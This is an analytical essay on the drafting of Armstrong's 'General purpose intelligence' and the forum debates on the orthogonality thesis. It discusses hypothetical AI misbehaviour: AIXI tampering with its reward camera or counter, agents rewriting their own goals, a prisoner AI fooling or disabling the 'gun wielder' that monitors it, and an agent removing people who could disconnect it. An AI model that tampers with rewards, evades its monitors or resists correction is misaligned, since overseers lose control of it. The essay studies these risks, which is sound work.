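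The commenter who proposed the Upscalability thesis thought human societies were a poor example for a different reason. A human society would accept very few goals in the long term, so claims 3 and 4 seemed to count against Armstrong. In the final text, Armstrong added a footnote to the words "highly motivated" in claim 3. He writes that a motivation "might simply be a threat", and imagines a truthful, powerful being that orders a society to design an algorithm with goal G, offering great goods for success and destruction for failure. The being also promises that the algorithm will never be used, so there are no moral objections to designing it.

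The footnote appears to be a response to the comment, because a society under this threat would try to design the algorithm whether or not it found G acceptable. However, Armstrong doesn't mention societies in his reply, so the connection is only likely. When he posted the final text of *General purpose intelligence*, a reader pointed out that he had described a threat combined with an offer, which can make a large difference to some agents. The footnote also supports claim 3 more than claim 4, because a society that pursues G to avoid destruction has survival as its final goal and G only as an instrumental one.

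### One failure among very many goals

Another commenter questioned how extreme the denial is. Making the seven claims about a goal picked at random would be extraordinary, but a person who denies the thesis says only that some goal meets the conditions. The commenter called this "a massive disjunction", meaning a claim that is true if even one possible goal meets them.

If each goal independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being impossible for a capable agent, any particular goal is almost certainly possible. But among ten thousand goals, the chance that at least one is impossible exceeds 99.99 per cent. Armstrong had already found a few impossible goals when he wrote his exclusions.

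The commenter was right about the logic, but the point only slightly weakens Armstrong's thesis, because he defends it for "more or less any" goal, which allows a handful of strange exceptions. To threaten the thesis, an opponent has to say that a large share of goals fail, which is again a strong claim unless the failures have a common cause. Moral realism, combined with the premises about knowledge and motivation, would supply one, because it would rule out every seriously immoral goal together. The probability of that depends on how plausible those premises are, not on how many goals they exclude.

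### Goals that would not last

The commenter who raised the point about societies also described a way to reject orthogonality without accepting claim 1. An efficient agent with goal G might be possible but "value-unstable". If its values could drift even slightly, it would soon move away from G towards "the right goal system", like a ball that can in theory rest on top of a hill but rolls down at the slightest push.

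The commenter thought this weaker position was enough for practical purposes. If it is true, a machine with harmful goals could come only from a deliberate attempt to create one, not from bugs or ignorance. Any builder who left room for the machine's goals to drift would end up with a good machine.

Strictly, unstable agents don't contradict the restricted thesis. Armstrong says in both versions that he is discussing which states are possible, and that he won't try to show that intelligence and goals can vary freely in a dynamical sense. An agent that holds G briefly is still a possible agent. But he isn't consistent about this, because he sets aside the agent that wants to be an idiot partly on the grounds that it won't remain intelligent for long. An opponent can fairly ask why instability should count against that goal and not others.

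The commenter who raised the drift objection, however, doesn't explain why small errors would push an agent's values towards the right ones. Bostrom also argued that a capable agent would have a reason to guard against drift, since it is less likely to achieve G if it stops wanting G. Armstrong replied that he would see whether he could integrate the issue better, and that such arguments could wait until the foundations were strong. The final text's discussion of theoretical agents doesn't mention drift.

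### What AIXI maximises

A commenter answered the draft's statement about AIXI with a reply that began "False". The commenter said that AIXI as defined can maximise only a sensory reward channel, not a utility function over the outside world. This was probably Yudkowsky, since the LessWrong post *The Problem with AIXI* attributes a closely related criticism to him, though that isn't proof.

Suppose a builder wants AIXI to make paperclips. AIXI observes the world only through its inputs, so the builder points a camera at a tray and connects it to a counter, which sends a reward of 1 for each paperclip in view. AIXI could earn rewards by bending wire into paperclips. It could also hold a photograph of a million paperclips in front of the camera, or rewire the counter to send the largest possible number all day. It will choose whichever plan it expects to bring the most reward, even if it correctly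 predicts that the tray will be empty, because it maximises reward rather than the number of real paperclips.

The builder wants a high value of *U*(*w*), where *w* is the state of the world, but AIXI seeks a high total of *r*(*x*), where *x* is what reaches its sensors. The two coincide only while nobody, including AIXI, interferes with the connection between *w* and *x*. A better camera makes interference harder, but AIXI still maximises *r*(*x*) rather than *U*(*w*).

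The builder can't easily solve this by putting *U* into AIXI directly. AIXI makes its predictions using a huge collection of programs that represent the world in different ways. One might track atoms, another waves, and a third something no human has named. In the commenter's words, the programs "vary freely in ontology", meaning that they can differ in the kinds of things their models of the world contain. No program has to contain an item labelled "paperclip", so the builder has nothing to attach *U* to. The commenter added that Daniel Dewey had shown that the problem is not easy to fix.

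According to the reply, AIXI is the best possible maximiser of a function of its sense data if it has unlimited computing power and a device that can tell which programs halt, and if its world is computable and separated from it by a "Cartesian boundary". The boundary is named after Descartes, who thought of the mind as separate from the physical world. Only sensory data and actions cross it, so AIXI's own machinery isn't part of the world it models. A real machine is part of the world, so its actions can damage or alter the machine itself.

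Armstrong thanked the commenter and said he would see what he could rescue and what he needed to rework. A second commenter told him that he overreached, objecting in particular to the word "trivially". Armstrong had named two computable substitutes for AIXI. AIXItl is a version with limits on running time and program length, and the Gödel machine rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that doing so is an improvement. The commenter doubted that either would be intelligent even with unlimited resources. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, restricts what a system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs, and the commenter understood Yudkowsky to believe that this would stop a Gödel machine almost at once. The commenter also said that nobody could rule out that any given design would tamper with its own rewards, and warned that philosophers would have good reason to distrust a paper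 that called such a claim trivial.

### Dmytry's mirror box

Armstrong had seen a version of this problem before he posted the draft. In *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, the user Dmytry replied to Slepnev's dialogue about a paperclip machine by pointing out that such a machine has senses but no ready-made counter of real paperclips. If asked for as many paperclips as possible, it might put one in a box of mirrors and count infinitely many, or edit its own program so that the goal counted as achieved. Dmytry insisted that these were valid solutions to the goal as the builder wrote it, even if the builder disliked them. Armstrong thanked Dmytry in the draft, but he still wrote in it that AIXI could take any utility function.

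Slepnev answered with a machine in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The machine starts with a complete description of its world, including a copy of itself. It searches for an output that it can prove will lead to many paperclips, produces that output and halts. Dmytry asked why the machine wouldn't launch a glider, a pattern that travels across the grid, to strike its own memory and change the goal to one already satisfied. Slepnev replied that the machine is looking for a number that solves a particular equation. A number that would cause somebody to rewrite the equation later doesn't solve the original one, so the machine rejects it.

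Eugine_Nier thought that Slepnev's mathematics was correct but that the machine was far from general intelligence, because it starts with a perfect model of its world and takes no input from its surroundings. Slepnev agreed. He suggested that the machine could design a successor able to sense things and modify itself, much as Armstrong's super-agent designs a real-world AI, but admitted that the first machine would still have to do all the hard work. He said people did not yet understand how an AI should sense things or modify itself.

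Dmytry also conceded that it is clearly possible to make a narrow AI, rigged to fill the game world with blocks. This matters for a thesis about what could exist in theory, because a machine like Slepnev's has a goal about the world and no reason to tamper with itself. He lacked an agent that learns about an unfamiliar world through its senses and still cares about that world. A reader of *The Problem with AIXI* later suggested giving such an agent a utility function over its model of the world, which would leave the hard problem of defining the function people want.

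A commenter on the draft, probably Dmytry again, used the difficulty to make an argument about orthogonality itself. The commenter argued that building a general problem solver is a separate task from giving a machine any motivation about the real world, so someone could do the first without the second. "Too much orthogonality, no risk", the commenter wrote. But an agent that cares only about its reward could still be dangerous. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* describes "reward hijacking" as the default, dangerous failure of reinforcement learning, and says such an agent might neutralise threats. A person who could disconnect the counter would be one such threat.

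### What Armstrong changed

Armstrong rewrote the passage for the final text:

| | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Goals covered | Any goal, treated as a utility function | Any measurable goal, paired with a reward signal |
| What AIXI maximises | Any utility function | Any reward signal |
| AIXItl and Gödel machines | "accomplish comparable levels of efficiency" | "approximate AIXI's efficiency" |
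| Another ideal agent | None | An advisor like Laplace's demon |
| Verdict | "seems trivially true" | "seems true" |

He also added a footnote to the word "measurable", saying that measuring a goal raises subtle issues with the symbol grounding problem and similar problems, and that he will ignore these issues. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a symbol inside a machine comes to refer to something outside it, for instance how a number in the counter comes to refer to paperclips.

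These changes make the description of AIXI accurate, but they don't repair the argument that depended on it. In the final text, an agent gets a reward for achieving the states of the world that the goal calls for. In cases like the photograph and the rewired counter, this is true only if the measurement can't be fooled. The commenter and Dmytry were asking whether it can be, and the footnote excludes their question. The super-agent argument has the same weakness, because a designer like AIXI would want an AI that secured the designer's reward, and that AI might not make paperclips.

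The new advisor is modelled on a being imagined by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which could calculate the whole future from the laws of physics. Armstrong's version is a supercomputer "outside the universe" that works out the course of events and advises an obedient agent inside, which has a measurable goal. The advisor already understands physics, so there is no question about how it will represent the world, and nothing inside the universe can tamper with it. It could tell the agent which action would lead to the most actual paperclips. A paperclip would still have to be defined in physical terms, but this seems possible in principle. If so, the advisor gives Armstrong what AIXI couldn't, at least for an agent that exists only in theory.

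A moral realist may object to the word "obedient". Armstrong stipulates that the agent will keep its goal and follow the advice, whereas the realist expects anything that understands the world so well to care about right and wrong. The best answer is probably that the advisor only calculates, so the realist would have to explain how calculating the future gives a machine a motive, or why the agent would stop obeying once it had the results.

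Losing AIXI as an example weakens the orthogonality thesis less than it weakened Armstrong's proof. Arbital makes the same point about AIXItl, which can care only about functions of its sensory data and would be hard to adapt to care about creating huge diamonds. It adds that orthogonality requires only that each goal have at least one possible agent, not that every design suit every goal. AIXI doesn't support moral realism either, because an agent that seizes its own reward channel has not adopted its builder's goal but has not become moral.

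A later preprint, *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, attacks the thesis through a different feature of AIXI. AIXI measures the length of programs on a reference computer, called a universal Turing machine, which somebody has to choose. According to the preprint's abstract, this choice can make AIXI perform arbitrarily well or badly, so intelligence depends on how an agent is embodied. This is a serious problem for calling AIXI the best possible agent, as Armstrong does in both versions, but it is less clearly a problem for orthogonality. An agent's intelligence could depend on its machinery without depending on its goals, and a builder who had chosen a good reference computer could still connect the agent to any reward signal.

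## Agents people could build, and agents they probably will build

A mind that could exist in theory may still be beyond human engineering, and people may be able to build a mind that nobody ever will. For any final goal G, it helps to separate three claims:

1. A highly intelligent agent with goal G is possible.
2. People could build such an agent, if they can build AI at all.
3. People are likely to build one.

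It takes more evidence to show that people could build an agent than to show that the agent is possible, and more still to show that they probably will build it. Similarly, an architect could design a hospital shaped like a teapot, and a firm could build it, but a patient has no reason to expect one.

Armstrong's restricted thesis, which he defended with ideal agents, concerns only what is possible. In the next part of *General purpose intelligence*, he turned to what people could build, starting with machines about as capable as humans. Many of his critics on the forum cared mostly about what people are likely to build, and doubted that his arguments were very relevant to that.

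### Giving a human-level machine a goal

The orthogonality thesis is easiest to defend for a machine whose utility function is separate from its planner, because a builder can change the goal by replacing the function and keeping the planner. In the final text, Armstrong added that the function has to be prescriptive, meaning that it is written into the program and controls what the machine does. A descriptive function only summarises preferences that an agent has for other reasons. An economist might use one to describe a shopper's choices, but editing it wouldn't change what the shopper wants. Armstrong accepts that neural networks, evolved programs and humans have no separate utility function to replace, so he looks for arguments that would cover them too.

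Most of his evidence comes from the variety of human goals. He assumes that people who can program an AI could give it a goal similar to any that a human has had. This is easiest to accept for an upload, a digital copy of a particular person's mind. For other designs, he argues that evolution has already produced humanlike minds, that designers have no other real model of general intelligence to imitate, and that human goals are the easiest for them to understand. His list of human types includes religious saints, serial killers, firefighters, conceptual artists and the many people who used to enjoy public executions. He adds that even the people in a book of famous lives had a wide range of motives, although most were acceptable enough to their own societies to rise in them.

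Müller and Cannon argue that a mind able to evaluate its goals would reconsider indefensible ones. Many cruel people could reflect as well as their neighbours and stayed cruel, which is some evidence against this. But none of them was far more intelligent than every other human, so a moral realist can still expect a superintelligence to be different.

A commenter on the draft objected that some of Armstrong's examples were not really final goals, because some people with strong sexual fetishes would be happy without them and some serial killers dislike their compulsion. Armstrong, presumably, replied that he had made an existence argument, so it hardly mattered if some people were not examples. Another commenter, addressed by a reader as David, asked, "Just how diverse is human motivation?" He pointed out that people with very different life plans risk ending up in the same situation if they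 try heroin, because their brains' reward systems are so similar. If everyone ultimately seeks pleasure, Armstrong's saints and firefighters show that humans have many instrumental goals but perhaps only one final goal.

Armstrong half agrees, since he says himself that instrumental goals seem far more varied in humans than final ones. His next argument tries to turn this variety to use. Someone with a gun to your head can make you do almost anything. Your final goal is simply not to get shot, but you put great effort into whatever the gunman orders, and the gun has not made you any less intelligent. Armstrong proposes building both people into one machine:

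1. One part is a human-level AI that values its own survival above everything else.
2. Another part, the "gun wielder", measures progress towards G. It can be quite stupid, as long as it can tell whether things are going well.
3. If progress stalls, the gun wielder punishes or erases the first part.

The first part then works hard to achieve G, and the machine as a whole behaves like an intelligent agent with that goal. Armstrong offers a milder version based on employment. Some people will organise the logistics of a genocide or write long press releases they don't agree with, because they need the money. If a programmer could capture the relationship between company and employee in a single algorithm, an internal reward signal could replace the money.

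The weak point is the gun wielder. The first part, the prisoner, cares about surviving, not about G, so fooling or disabling the gun wielder would serve it just as well, much as rewiring the paperclip counter would serve AIXI. The problem is worse when the gun wielder is stupid and the prisoner is clever. Armstrong says that a humanlike prisoner would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, as hostages with Stockholm syndrome come to sympathise with their captors, and would then need no gun wielder. That might happen, but he also says that the prisoner need not be humanlike at all, and one that isn't might never adopt the goal.

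Armstrong adds several shorter suggestions. Builders could reward a saintly AI for ever more saintly behaviour, or run societies of fast AIs under different evolutionary pressures. They could flip a few bits at random to produce new goals, then use evolution to restore any lost intelligence. They could make an "anti-agent" whose only goal is to frustrate somebody else's plans, even after that person has died. They could also combine two agents into one program and have them negotiate a joint goal. Armstrong expects the combined agent to lose little ability, since committees of two can work very well.

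Both versions of *General purpose intelligence* conclude that these methods can "nearly certainly" produce a human-level AI with any goal that humans can comprehend. That is a lot of confidence in untried methods. Random changes to a program usually break it. Armstrong says that evolution would probably undo some of the change in goals, but he gives no reason to think it would repair the intelligence without undoing most of that change.

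### Examples that may have come from the April thread

Some of this material resembles comments in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*. A user called gRR gave the example of computer games, where programmers can set any winning condition they like. They could make a medieval fantasy game where the aim is to collect paperclips, and pay players real money for each one. The players would then act as paperclip maximisers inside the game. In Armstrong's employee example, pay likewise leads an intelligent agent to pursue an arbitrary task in earnest.

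Someone replied to gRR with the example of The Sims, a game about running a household. The game rewards players for improving their character's status, but many normal people prefer to lock the character in a room without food or a toilet and then kill it in a fire. The user Emile added that torture and execution used to be major forms of entertainment. Armstrong's draft includes both examples. He mentions the public spectacles in his list of human motives, and a footnote there describes people torturing their characters in The Sims.

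Armstrong had read at least part of this exchange. When another user said that he would torture a stranger for a billion dollars, Armstrong asked whether he would do it for altruistic reasons. So Armstrong probably took the pair of examples from the thread, although neither gRR nor Emile appears under those names in his acknowledgements. The evidence that he took the employee example from the thread is weaker. When somebody developed gRR's idea into a way of controlling a benevolent AI, Armstrong answered that he had "already got that idea". He may also have thought of other ideas before he read them in the thread.

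gRR later gave up the original suggestion. He thought that normal people would refuse to torture a character who seemed real enough, however much money they were offered, and that a truly friendly AI would refuse as well. Armstrong avoids this problem by specifying a prisoner that values survival above everything else. But a builder then needs to know how to make an AI with that final goal before using it to produce any others.

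### How the method limits the goal

Wei Dai raised a more basic problem in the April thread. He doubted that Armstrong would find a very good argument for or against the thesis, because each way of building AI limits the goals it can produce, and nobody yet knew which ways would work or which would come first. An upload would have human motives, apart from random drift or damage, and it seemed impossible to him to create one that wanted only to fill the universe with paperclips. Programs evolved in a computer might have a different range of motives, and simulated biological evolution might lead to another. The thesis therefore depends on whether people can build certain kinds of AI, such as a general optimiser that accepts almost any objective, and he didn't think that was safe to assume.

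In his draft, Armstrong imagines changing a charity worker's goal to making paperclips, which is close to what Wei Dai thought impossible. Armstrong reasonably concedes that this change is "more speculative". A charity worker's concern for lives is presumably connected to sympathy, memories and beliefs about suffering, and nobody knows how to find a single part of the brain where an engineer could replace that concern with the goal of making paperclips.

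Wei Dai's point also exposes a gap in the draft's main claim about human-level machines. Armstrong says that if people can build them at all, they can build them with more or less any final goal. But if uploading turned out to be the only method that works, people could build human-level AI only with roughly the goals that humans have had, and the claim would be false. Armstrong would have to show that at least one workable method can produce machines with a wide range of goals. His gun wielder is an attempt at this, but it has all the problems of measuring a goal.

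Dmytry agreed with Wei Dai and added that an AI that starts out stupid and improves itself can't begin with a goal such as maximising paperclips, because it needs an accurate model of the world even to represent that goal. He also thought that the thesis could be true even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the goals that a self-improving AI might start with led to the destruction of mankind, so its truth would not show how great the danger was. He made this number up, but the logic is right, because a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals exist puts no limit on how rare they are.

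TheAncientGeek concluded from Wei Dai's comment that if the dangerous machines need a design that keeps goals and planning separate, researchers can choose a different design. That would help only if the alternative produced good goals, and a design that ties goals to ability could tie them to bad ones. A later forum post, *Orthogonality is expensive*, discusses an essay by a writer called Beren and says that full generality is prohibitively expensive. On this view, designs vary in how close they come to a machine that could pursue any goal equally well. People might still be able to build an AI with an odd goal, but it would cost more or work less well, so engineers with a budget would tend to build something else.

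### Goertzel's interdependency thesis

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who chaired the company Novamente and founded a series of conferences on artificial general intelligence, stated the complaint about likelihood most bluntly. In April 2012 he was debating by letter with Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) discusses Bostrom's paper at length. Goertzel allowed that the orthogonality thesis might be true, "but who cares about possibility 'in principle'?" He asked whether any level of intelligence is plausibly likely to occur with almost any final goal in practice, and he really doubted it.

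Goertzel proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" as an alternative. He wrote that intelligence and final goals are "in practice highly and subtly interdependent", so a system's level of intelligence will be highly correlated with the final goals it is likely to have. This doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis, just as height and weight are strongly correlated in humans even though a very tall person can be very light. Goertzel thought Bostrom erred by considering intelligence "in a sort of mathematical vacuum", because real systems come out of a messy world that makes some combinations of intelligence and goals much more common than others.

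Goertzel mainly objected to Bostrom's remark that it would probably be easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. The remark is about likelihood as well as possibility, because what is easier to build is presumably more likely to appear, and Goertzel complained that Bostrom gave no evidence for it. He argued that calculating pi is a fairly simple operation that doesn't need superintelligence, so it may be a very unlikely goal for a superintelligence to have. If somebody tried to build such a machine and connected it to the real world, he thought it would very likely end up pursuing some "less idiotic goal".

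Muehlhauser replied that he didn't understand why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal was stupid and change it. He said a machine that wanted to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, would be very good at working on it. A reader added that plenty of humans are already obsessed with pi, inventing algorithms, proving theorems and building custom supercomputers to calculate it, so the subject could keep a great intelligence busy. This is a good answer to the suggestion that pi is too simple for a clever mind, but it doesn't show that anyone is likely to build a machine that cares only about pi.

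Goertzel had a strong intuition that OpenCog, the AI system he was working on, would turn out benevolent if people raised it properly, but he said he could rationally argue only that it "might". He thought the Singularity Institute also had strong intuitions and much weaker arguments. So neither side had a worked-out estimate of which goals people would give their machines.

The interdependency thesis soon came up in the comments on Armstrong's draft. One commenter found both it and the orthogonality thesis "to be rather obviously true" and wondered why the forum spent so much time on orthogonality. The commenter said the space of all possible minds is about as relevant to real AI as all the possible arrangements of a person's molecules are to the children that person might have.

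Another comment explained how the correlation might arise. It said that human organisations will build the first superintelligences, or the machines that build them, and will choose goals through "extremely narrow socio-economic filters". A goal has to be useful enough for somebody to pay for and simple enough for engineers to achieve. A later comment in the same exchange named machines that maximise profit and machines designed around human interests as two likely results.

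Profit is not a very reassuring example, because a company that maximises profit can do a good deal of harm even while laws and competitors restrain it, and a superintelligence might escape both. Filters of this kind make it unlikely that anyone would deliberately build a paperclip maximiser, but they don't make a safe machine likely. They also act on what builders intend, which may differ from what the builders get. In the April thread, the user XiXiDu asked why anyone would build an AI that followed its instructions literally and ignored their purpose. roystgnr answered that people also build web browsers and email programs for harmless purposes, and that these have a history of suddenly taking over the whole computer.

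### Who has to prove what

One commenter on the draft thought that Armstrong, by defending a thesis at all, needlessly made it sound as if his side had something to prove. The commenter called the orthogonality thesis "both stronger and weaker than we need" and thought it would be enough to point out that nobody, including Goertzel, knows anything useful about which goals go with very great ability. Anyone who claims that ability reveals something about goals would then have to defend that claim.

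The commenter was reposting an earlier comment that had received no replies. Somebody made a very similar point under *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, telling an opponent that there was no reason to believe "any particular non-orthogonality thesis" without specific arguments. A contributor to the April thread had also thought the forum was claiming more than it needed, writing that motivation and intelligence don't have to be orthogonal, "they just have to not be parallel."

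The commenter who had described the socio-economic filters replied that a superintelligence doesn't appear from nowhere. If people know one exists, they know somebody developed it, and its goals are much more likely than not to derive from its creators' goals. Its intelligence is therefore at least partly informative about its goals. The first commenter accepted this as an example of a specific argument, but said it didn't support the claim that a superintelligence wouldn't cover the universe in smiley faces "because that's a stupid thing to do".

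Both were right, because they were discussing different sources of information. Suppose that ninety of the world's hundred most capable machines come from companies that train them to make money. Someone who learns that a machine is highly capable can then guess that it pursues profit. But the guess depends on what those companies do, and it would be just as reasonable for a weaker machine from the same company. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to reject stupid or immoral goals has to claim that a machine's intelligence is evidence about its goals even when we already know who built it and how. The argument from filters doesn't depend on that claim.

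The burden of proof falls on the pessimist too. If nobody knows which goals go with great ability, nobody can say on that basis alone that a superintelligence will probably be harmful. Armstrong came close to saying so in the April thread. He was replying to a comment, probably by Will Newsome, which complained that people were moving from "we can imagine such an AI" to "it is probably possible" and then to "it is probable". Armstrong set out his reasoning in four assumptions:

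1. The AI will be able to kill humans at very low cost or risk to itself.
2. Humans use resources very inefficiently.
3. More resources help with most of the goals an AI could have.
4. Most of those goals are not friendly to humans.

He concluded that most AIs "will kill us by default" and said that the last assumption was somewhat related to the orthogonality thesis. But "most goals" refers to the goals an AI could have, while "most AIs" seems to refer to the AIs people will build. TheAncientGeek asked which he meant and objected that no engineering process corresponds to "a random dip into mind space". Another user, jacob_cannell, observed that most possible goals will never be realised in any machine.

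To connect the two, Armstrong needed a reason to think that builders will miss their target. The forum member shminux, whom Armstrong later thanked, supplied one in the same thread. He suspected that the first AI's motives would be random, because people hardly ever get a difficult task right the first time, and cited the rockets that blew up before one flew. But a program with a bug usually does something close to what its author wanted, so a flawed goal would probably be close to the intended one rather than random. None of these comments settles whether an AI with such a goal would be safe.

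### The Bayesian section

Armstrong's draft has a section about likelihood, or at least about ignorance, called "Bayesian Orthogonality thesis". In it, he admits that his claims about what people could build will become less important over time. As research advances, people will learn which methods work, what tasks AI will do and whether designers can install the goals they want. Armstrong writes that by the eve of the first AIs, the thesis "will likely have pretty much collapsed". People could still in theory build an AI with any goal, but it would probably have either the goals its designers intended or goals resulting from certain specific errors.

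Until then, he argued, people remain "in the grip of" a Bayesian version. As far as anyone knows now, if people could build superintelligent AI at all, they could give it almost any goal, subject to the usual exclusions.

A commenter, almost certainly Wei Dai, told Armstrong that this didn't seem right. (Armstrong later referred in the same discussion to what he had "said to Wei", which fits his reply to this comment.) The commenter argued that although a Bayesian thinks in terms of probabilities, Armstrong's statement was still about what people could build. The commenter added that if Armstrong meant that people should treat every goal as equally probable, that was "clearly wrong".

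Treating an AI's possible goals as equally probable is wrong partly because the result depends on how one sorts them. Someone who divides them into moral and immoral goals gives a moral AI a 50 per cent chance. Someone who divides them into saving lives, making paperclips, calculating pi and proving theorems gives saving lives a 25 per cent chance. Ignorance gives neither person a reason to prefer one division over the other. They also know some things already, such as that far more people want an AI that cures diseases than one that counts sand.

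Armstrong promised to restructure the section and explained his point. Some philosophers argue that although we don't know which moral theory is true, a rational being would certainly find it. He wanted to show that, from our perspective, this is the same as saying the AI's goals could end up anywhere. He had used the word "Bayesian" because he regarded not knowing the true moral theory as ignorance like any other.

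His explanation has some force against a philosopher who is confident that a superintelligence will find the moral truth and has no idea what that truth is, because such a philosopher can't promise that people will like the result. But few moral realists are that ignorant. They may be unsure whether utilitarianism or some theory of rights is correct and still be very sure that the true theory forbids killing everyone for paperclips, so they have some idea what an AI will want.

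### What changed in the final text

The Bayesian section is missing from the final text of *General purpose intelligence*. Armstrong also weakened his claims about what people could build.

| | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI, in the abstract | "we can build them with any goal" | "an extremely broad spectrum of goals" |
| Human-level AI, in the argument | "more or less any final goals" | "extremely little constraint" on final goals |
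| Superintelligent AI, in the argument | "more or less any goals" | "extremely little constraint" on final goals |
| Strength of the case for agents people could build | No general disclaimer | Does not "prove" the thesis, but raises its likelihood |
| Relevance to AI designers | An opening note says that the paper is mainly for philosophers | A new section, 1.2, limits it mainly to a warning |
| Ignorance about future AI | The Bayesian section | None |

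In section 1.2, "Orthogonality in practice for AI designers", Armstrong says that the arguments are all theoretical. In practice, a specific team will build the first AIs, using specific methods and with specific goals in mind. The team may train a machine through contact with certain people, or by having it understand certain ethical principles, and whatever its method, it will probably aim for a narrow range of the possible goals. It may also install exactly the goals it chose and realise only later that they weren't the ones it really wanted. Armstrong concludes that, for designers, the thesis is mainly a warning to work carefully on their machines' goals.

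Wei Dai very probably deserves much of the credit for these changes. He had criticised the Bayesian section and raised the worry that AI researchers would feel unfairly attacked. Armstrong responded to that worry by promising a disclaimer, and the final text contains one. He had promised only to restructure the Bayesian section, but section 1.2 keeps its most useful admission, that real projects will aim at particular goals. No surviving comment explains why Armstrong replaced "more or less any" with "extremely little constraint", though Wei Dai's point about uploads would have been a good reason.

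The revision is not quite consistent. Section 1.2 itself describes one of the paper's claims as "if we could build an AI, we could build one with any goal", the stronger wording that Armstrong had removed from the abstract. He also says that the weaker thesis has "nearly all" the relevant practical implications of the strong one. That claim is fair if the main implication for designers is a warning, since they should take care even if high intelligence rules out a few goals.

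"Extremely little constraint" on the goals a machine could have is compatible with most machines sharing a goal. Suppose high intelligence rules out only three of a thousand goals that people might give a machine. Even so, 990 of the next thousand machines might share a single goal because they all came from similar companies using similar methods. Armstrong's weaker thesis and Goertzel's interdependency thesis would then both be true. Armstrong didn't argue that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice, or that a machine's goals are close to random, though "little constraint" could be misread that way.

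Armstrong says that people should not presume a superintelligence is moral, and that they have to find out its goals directly or, in a phrase he added to the conclusion of the final text, "figure out a way of programming them in". Bostrom took a similar view in his 2014 book. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 9*, he wrote that people may be able to predict a highly intelligent agent's motives despite the orthogonality thesis, for example by knowing what goals its designers meant it to have. He and Goertzel therefore had fairly similar views on what people can learn from a machine's origins, but they disagreed about whether a superintelligence would keep a goal as pointless as calculating pi.

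## Would superintelligences converge on the same goals?

A moral realist can accept that people could build a human-level machine with a cruel goal and still hope that the machine would lose that goal once it became far more intelligent. Armstrong thought the orthogonality thesis "seems the most vulnerable" at this point. He conceded that whatever process produced a superintelligence, such as directed evolution, repeated self-improvement or design by a committee of AIs, might be unable to give it some of the goals that are possible in theory.

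Armstrong names two claims that an opponent of orthogonality might make. The incompleteness thesis, in the draft of *General purpose intelligence*, is that "there are some goals" that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. The convergence thesis is that all such superintelligences would have "one of a small set of goals". Armstrong says that incompleteness would be enough to contradict orthogonality, but that people are often arguing about convergence.

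### How the two claims changed

The draft's version of incompleteness barely conflicted with Armstrong's position. He was defending "more or less any" goal, which allows for a few exceptions. If one odd goal turned out to be unreachable, such as making exactly seven paperclips on every planet, incompleteness would be true and the orthogonality thesis would be almost unaffected. In the final text of *General purpose intelligence*, incompleteness is the claim that "large categories of goals" are out of reach, which contradicts even Armstrong's weakened claim that intelligence puts extremely little constraint on goals.

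Armstrong also had to explain what he meant by a small set of goals. One commenter read the convergence thesis as "trivially true", because the superintelligences that humans design will be a tiny fraction of all possible ones, and their goals a tiny fraction of all possible goals. The commenter asked, "Small relative to what?" In the final text, Armstrong defines "small" as "smaller than the space of current human motivations". This definition is clear but odd, since he also calls the range of human motivations vast. Superintelligences would count as having converged even if their possible goals were all those any human has had, except those of serial killers.

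A stronger claim is easier to reject because it can be wrong in more ways. A commenter on the draft, almost certainly Tim Tyler, wrote that Armstrong seemed to want "a too-strong claim" in order to criticise it. He suggested a "partial convergence" thesis instead, on which goals that come from evolution share certain tendencies. Somebody, presumably Armstrong, replied that the incompleteness thesis was already weaker than that. Tyler answered that a little more effort might produce a reasonable position "that's neither very weak nor wrong". The revised incompleteness thesis is closer to such a position. Armstrong added Tyler to his acknowledgements, but no comment connects Tyler to the new wording.

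Most moral realists need only incompleteness, the claim that there are some goals no superintelligence would pursue. They expect superintelligences to avoid seriously immoral goals, which are a large category, but not to all want the same thing. Refuting convergence therefore doesn't refute their view. Armstrong says his main argument also works against incompleteness, but "in a weaker fashion", because it is more plausible that some types of goals are unreachable.

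Armstrong had started with a more modest aim. In *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, the user Normal_Anomaly guessed that Armstrong wanted to refute the claim that improving intelligence always changes motivation "to the same set of goals". Armstrong said he really wanted to show that intelligence puts some constraints on motivation, but that motivation can still vary "far beyond what we humans usually imagine".

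### Designers who want to keep their goal

Suppose a gang builds an AI to run an extortion racket and suspects that very intelligent machines turn honest. An honest machine would earn the gang nothing, so the gang will do all it can to stop the change. Armstrong says that immoral designers would program their AI not to care about morality and would use every trick they had to keep its goals from drifting. The same applies to an AI that designs its own successor. He concludes that the convergence thesis requires all of the following, for the vast majority of goals G:

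1. A superintelligence with goal G is possible.
2. There is an entity with goal G that can build a superintelligence.
3. Whenever that entity tries to build one with goal G, it fails, and the machine's goals converge on something else.
4. This happens even if the entity knows about the convergence and tries to avoid it.
5. If the entity builds the superintelligence by improving itself step by step, it can't do so in a way that preserves G.

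The fifth requirement appears only in the final text. It covers agents that improve themselves, where failure seems harder to explain. A designer who builds a separate machine has to put the goal into it and may make a mistake, as programmers often do. A self-improving agent already has the goal but must preserve it through every change, and the later changes will be made by a mind much cleverer than the original.

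A realist who thinks a cruel superintelligence is impossible will reject the first requirement, which Armstrong takes from his argument about agents that could exist in theory. The list therefore works best against someone who grants that such a machine could exist but thinks nobody could build it.

Wanting to preserve a goal doesn't guarantee the ability to do it. Strict parents may warn a clever daughter against losing her faith at university and see her lose it anyway. A designer has an advantage over the parents because he can edit the program, but he needs to know which edit will keep the goal in place when the machine understands far more than he does.

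Armok_GoB imagined an AI that shuts down any moral inquiry that threatens its goal. If such a machine is possible even in theory, he wrote in *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a supposedly universal morality is "just a very powerful attractor". An attractor is a state that many different starting points lead to. Many agents might come to adopt that morality, but an agent that saw it as a threat to its goal could avoid it.

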